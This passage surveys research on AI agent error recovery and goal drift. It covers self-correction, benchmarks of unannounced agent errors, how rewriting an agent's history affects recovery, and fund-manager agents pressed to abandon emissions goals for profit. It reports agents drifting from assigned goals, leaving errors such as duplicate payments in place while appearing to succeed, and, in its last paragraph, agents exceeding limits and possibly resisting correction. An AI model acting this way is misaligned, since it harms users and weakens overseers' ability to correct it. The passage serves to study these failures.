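A model can learn to correct itself without a reward. Tsui tested two Llama models that had learned only by copying reasoning from a dataset of 600,000 examples containing corrections. On average, their blind spots were 84.1% smaller than those of the ordinary Llama models used for comparison. But the examples came from DeepSeek-R1, which had trained with reinforcement learning, so a reward had influenced which corrections the models could copy. Hou and colleagues' comparison of copying and reward on math problems had the same complication.

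Zhang and colleagues also added reinforcement learning in three environments. Agents that started with early experience outperformed those that started with cloning alone, and agents that went straight to reinforcement learning did worst. As in the robot experiments, a model seems to need both useful initial behavior and practice in states the demonstrations leave out.

### Errors that nobody announces

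Recovery is harder when an agent's mistake changes something outside the text, but agents still repair many of their mistakes on a screen. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents based on four models from 2025 and early 2026. Without help, the agents fixed 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. In one case, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, then went back to the airline's site and resumed the search. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no clear sign of having recognized the error. Duan and colleagues note that simply continuing with a task can sometimes resolve an error.

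Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, studied errors that are harder to see, such as when an agent working for a phone company turns on roaming for the wrong line and receives a message that the change succeeded. They collected 129 such errors from agents' real attempts at tasks, restored the exact situation after each one, and had 12 models take over. A recovery counted as complete only if the model undid the error and finished the task without damaging anything else. If there was a user, the model also had to tell the user about the error.

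The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, made a complete recovery in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a repair plan. The other models, many of them considerably older, did much worse. This is how often the 12 models corrected the error, whether or not they finished the task:

| Help given | Errors corrected in about 1,440 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 33 |
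| The location of the wrong action | 33 |
| A repair plan | 151 |

If these failures were like Tsui's blind spot, pointing out the wrong action should have led to many more corrections. It made almost no difference for most models, so they probably also had trouble working out what to do. GPT-6.1-sol was an exception, correcting 9 of 38 errors in the phone-company and banking tasks without help, 11 with a notice, 14 with the error's location and 16 with a plan.

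The low recovery rates are partly due to how the test was designed. Fifteen of the errors were impossible to fix, and Dokme and colleagues had a proven fix for only 57. In most runs, the agent was also continuing another model's work. The standard for recovery was also stricter than finishing the task by any route. In a set of tasks involving everyday apps, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, sometimes including a duplicate payment. These would have counted as recoveries if the test had checked only whether the agent finished.

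Agents do better when a failure is obvious, as it was when the wind knocked down the towers in Everitt and colleagues' test. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) made software tools return errors while agents worked on a code-hosting site. The GPT "Sol" and Claude models in that study already completed the recoverable tasks, so extra advice could do little to improve their results.

### Cleaning up the record

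Deleting past errors from a model's input may reduce new ones, though it doesn't undo actions the model has already taken. It helped in Sinha and colleagues' adding task. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models also become more likely to repeat a command after seeing it fail, and attributes 83% of this effect to the presence of the command's text in the input.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. The agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, taking over at 319 points where an earlier agent had entered a wrong value. The score was the share of the next two or three unfinished squares that they got right, and these usually included the square with the wrong value.

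A truthful note giving the correct value beside the error raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. Rewriting the record to show that the agent had entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one, lowered the score from 50% to 44%. The note and the rewritten record both contained the right answer, so the agents weren't just copying any answer they could see. Pakhomov and colleagues leave open the possibility that agents use the record as a list of what remains to be done, which might explain the difference.

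A false record would have had much less effect on an agent that compared the grid with its task. These agents seem to have relied heavily on the record of their past actions, which makes that record a confound in a recovery test. If an experimenter changes the situation but leaves a record that indicates no problem, an agent may fail to recover because it trusts the record rather than because it is indifferent to the outcome.

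### Recovering from an error and keeping a goal

An agent can correct every mistake and still end up pursuing the wrong goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Technical Report* with a simulated fund manager. The agent's instructions set a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and it then received news articles and emails pressing it to maximize profit instead. Goal drift here means buying or keeping stocks that serve the competing goal, which an agent can do competently.

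When the agents faced only pressure, emphatic instructions greatly reduced drift. The agents had more difficulty returning to cutting emissions after temporarily pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. The agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at choosing new ones.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. They also replaced only the agent's past answers with nonsense, and drift increased with the number of replaced answers. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behavior, much as in self-conditioning, though the statistical evidence was weak.

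Newer models drift less under the pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, which resembles starting a robot in the middle of another policy's mistake. Several models drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

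Some of these models stated the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to repair the situation by selling the stocks they had inherited. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions partway through a run, which is like moving the door in the corridor. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning continued with the old one. We would expect this if they were repeating their earlier behavior, but they may not have registered that the instructions had changed. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched.

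Holding firmly to a goal can also be dangerous. Developers have reported agents that kept going past limits they should have respected, and Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drifting from their goals may also resist correction.
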